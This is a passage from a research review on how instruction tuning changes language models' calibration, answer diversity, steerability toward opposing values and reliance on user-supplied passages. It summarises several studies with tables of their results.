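The probability Gemma typically gave to the person's real answer (the geometric mean) fell from 0.22 to 0.017. It still picked the right answer nearly as often, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. Llama changed much less, so the size of the drop probably depends on how each developer tunes its models.

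These scores don't isolate the effect of the examples. Sorensen and colleagues averaged the loss over prompts with different numbers of examples, so a model that starts with a bad guess about people in general scores badly even if it learns from every example. Measuring how much the loss falls from the first example to the last would capture steerability more directly.

### Varied answers and the views of a population

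Many requests have many acceptable answers, and a user may want to see a range of them. Sorensen and colleagues chose 22 such tasks whose answers a program could check for validity, and had each model answer each task 100 times. They call the number of distinct valid answers the yield. The table gives average yields for the three families. Its last column is for models trained with Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' alternative to instruction tuning.

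| Prompt | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Adding three examples to the description increased the pretrained models' yield more than sevenfold, but the tuned models' yield slightly less than twofold. With only the description, fewer than 20 per cent of the pretrained models' answers were valid, compared with more than 70 per cent of the tuned models' answers, although the tuned models kept repeating themselves.

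The researchers also tested how well models reproduce a known distribution, such as the answers of a country's population to a survey question. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and the known one averaged 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the tuned ones. Tuning made the match worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.

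This comparison makes the pretrained models look somewhat better than they are, because the divergence covers only the valid answers. Pretrained models assigned those answers only about half of their probability, so sampling from them would often produce something other than a valid answer.

Spectrum Tuning starts from a pretrained model. Each training sequence has a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, though a fifth of the sequences omit the description. Only the outputs count towards the loss. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the description allows. It predicts later outputs better if it learns from the earlier ones.

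On five multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the new models' accuracy matched that of the pretrained models in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. Their loss was lower in 14 of the 15. They came closer to the target distributions than the pretrained models did in 10 of 21 comparisons and were further away in one. So the method mostly keeps the pretrained model's steerability while improving its probabilities and its response to descriptions.

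Spectrum Tuning doesn't replace ordinary instruction tuning. On general benchmarks, its models do about as well as pretrained ones and worse than instruction-tuned ones, and they often fail to follow precise requests such as "in five words". But it can repair much of the damage in an instruction-tuned model. On the multiple-choice tasks, it reduced the instruction-tuned models' loss from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the models trained with the standard method.

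### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Released models differ from their pretrained versions in many ways, so it's hard to tell what reduces steerability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, changed one thing at a time. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether a traveller should settle every stop in advance or decide along the way. Each question has two reasonable actions that reflect opposite values. The questions cover six pairs of opposing values, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each side of each pair, for a total of 12 training runs.

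They then measured which side the model chose by default on questions left out of training. They also measured steerability, the share of these questions on which the model would choose either side when the prompt told it to, and recognition, the share on which it could tell which action matched a description of each side. The table shows average percentages for Llama-3.1 with supervised training.

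| | Before training | After training | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows either side on request | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The training was meant to change the default, but it also reduced steerability. Steerability had already fallen to 27 per cent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates, and the loss was just as large on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

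Stronger training pressure increases the loss. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model, the best possible policy is

P(response) ∝ P₀(response) × exp(β × reward)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(0.5), or 1.6 to 1, at β = 5 and about 148 to 1 at β = 50. A slight preference in the training data can therefore become a near-certainty. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on preference pairs, and its steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 0.5 but fell below 25 per cent at β = 20.

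The near-zero figure for Llama exaggerates what the model had lost, because it comes from choices between two listed actions. The researchers also removed the options and asked for free text. Another model then rated how well each answer matched the requested side, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. For requests to take the side opposed by training, the rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The trained models could still argue, though less firmly, for a side whose option they almost never picked.

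The link between steerability and β is also weaker in free text. In the reinforcement learning runs, free-text steerability fell with longer training, but the models trained at the lowest β values ended up among the least steerable.

Dierking and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss of steerability: the model could no longer identify which answer a side called for, or it could but did not give that answer. Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition had also failed. Training the damaged models only to match answers with descriptions restored both recognition and steerability, and left the default largely unchanged. This supports the first explanation, but the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may simply have helped with the other.

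Failing to recognise the sides can't be the whole cause of the drop in steerability, because in a smaller experiment on American political surveys, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. It's also uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary instruction tuning, which combines many aims. GPT-4.1 mini had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment and was still highly steerable.

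### Passages supplied by the user

Tuning can also make a model worse at using a passage that contains the answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that only that sentence answered. They tested eight pairs of models and measured recall, the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the response.

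In six of the eight pairs, the tuned model with its chat template had lower recall than the pretrained model. Most of the drops were a few percentage points, but the largest was from 100 to 84.7 per cent. Without the template, that tuned model reached 99.3 per cent. All eight tuned models had higher recall without the template, so tuning had not removed their ability to find the sentence.

The researchers found that attention heads that attend to the user's text did so less when the template marked it as the user's turn. Shifting attention back to the text helped only a little. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, it raised recall from 92.1 to 93.8 per cent, compared with 95.8 without the template, and slightly lowered accuracy on a harder reading test. The change in attention may therefore be only part of the reason recall is lower with the template.

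Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn this behaviour from training examples they can answer without the user's text. They estimate, using an attention-based measure, that only 10 to 23 per cent of the instructions in three popular datasets depend on that text. They added a special token to those instructions during training, so that users could later add it to a prompt to make the model rely more on the text they supply. This improved results on a standard reading test by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in one of the nine, the rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

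In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested models throughout instruction tuning on passages that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. Reliance on the passage rose at first, as expected, then fell while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. This happened in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with three instruction datasets.

The models' reliance on context still fell when the training data shared no facts with the test, so they weren't just memorising the relevant answers. It also fell when every training example came with a passage, so a shortage of passages wasn't the cause either.

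Their explanation is that many passages repeat things the model already knows. Training raises the right answer's logit with a push proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's current probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a question about an unknown person can be answered only from the passage, and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.05. The push is 0.95, and it teaches the model to read the passage. Once such answers reach a probability of 0.98, the push is only 0.02. A question about a half-remembered fact, whose answer has a probability of 0.60, now has the larger push, at 0.40. The model can reduce the loss on that question by drawing on its memory, and attention moves away from the passage.

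Whether this decline is harmful depends on the passage. Pandere and colleagues treat the same kind of shift as a reasonable response to an unsupported falsehood. But if the passage is a company's announcement of its new chief executive, a model that sticks to the name from its training data gives the wrong answer. Researchers can't use a test built from false passages to tell whether a model has learned to be sceptical or to ignore passages altogether.

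The remedies Goyal and colleagues tried had limited effects. Adding passages with altered facts to the training data helped only on tasks similar to those in the added data. Updating only the weights that determine where attention goes helped on some tasks but could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

Later work has had more success by changing the training data. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained with relevant passages attend more to them and depend less on stored knowledge. An earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), gives detailed results for three pretrained models. The researchers placed a passage before each training response and excluded the passage's tokens from the loss. The table compares this method with standard instruction tuning on the same amount of data.

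| Model | Questions with conflicting passages, standard | Same, with passages in training | Average of 11 datasets, standard | Same, with passages in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The gains were largest where passages conflicted with the model's memory, but performance on some datasets got worse, and the trained models gradually forgot things they knew. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one model trained with passages and one trained without, and sending each question to the model that suits it. In their tests, this worked better than using one model trained on a mixture of both.

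*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, rules the model had seen often in training were no harder to override with contrary evidence in context than other rules. How often a model has seen something in training is therefore a poor guide to how easily context will override it.

### Explicit instructions and examples

Most users, however, steer a model by telling it what they want rather than by giving it examples, and tuned models follow such requests far better than pretrained ones. When Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description of the task, most of the tuned models' answers were valid, while most of the pretrained models' answers were not. The chat models Jeripity Venkata tested also still used the context they were given, since four of the five nearly always followed a single supplied statement, even a false one.

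Explicit instructions are not always enough. A writing style or a person's taste is easier to show than to describe. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, explicit steering prompts failed after one-sided training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* also cites work in which reasoning models overrode explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns.

A model's ability to follow instructions can differ from its ability to learn from examples because the two depend on different parts of the training. A model can follow an instruction that names the task by learning which responses go with which descriptions. When it is given only examples, it has to infer the task and revise its expectations with each new one. Conventional instruction data typically pairs each request with one good response, so training on it rewards a confident first answer and gives little practice in adjusting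 to several outputs from the same source.

Sorensen and colleagues tested this idea fairly directly by keeping the Spectrum Tuning data the same and changing only which outputs in each sequence counted towards the loss. The table shows the average number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts.

| Outputs that count | Prompt with a description | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7 | 42.1 |
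| First only | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| Last only | 17.1 | 35.4 |

Training on the first output alone, which resembles instruction tuning, made the models slightly better at working from a description and clearly worse at working from examples. Training on the last output alone more than halved the yield from descriptions and also reduced the yield from examples, so practice with examples doesn't necessarily make a model better at using them.

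Sorensen and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model, where one is available, to predict what a particular user would prefer. Companies often don't release the pretrained versions of their commercial models, so many users don't have this option.
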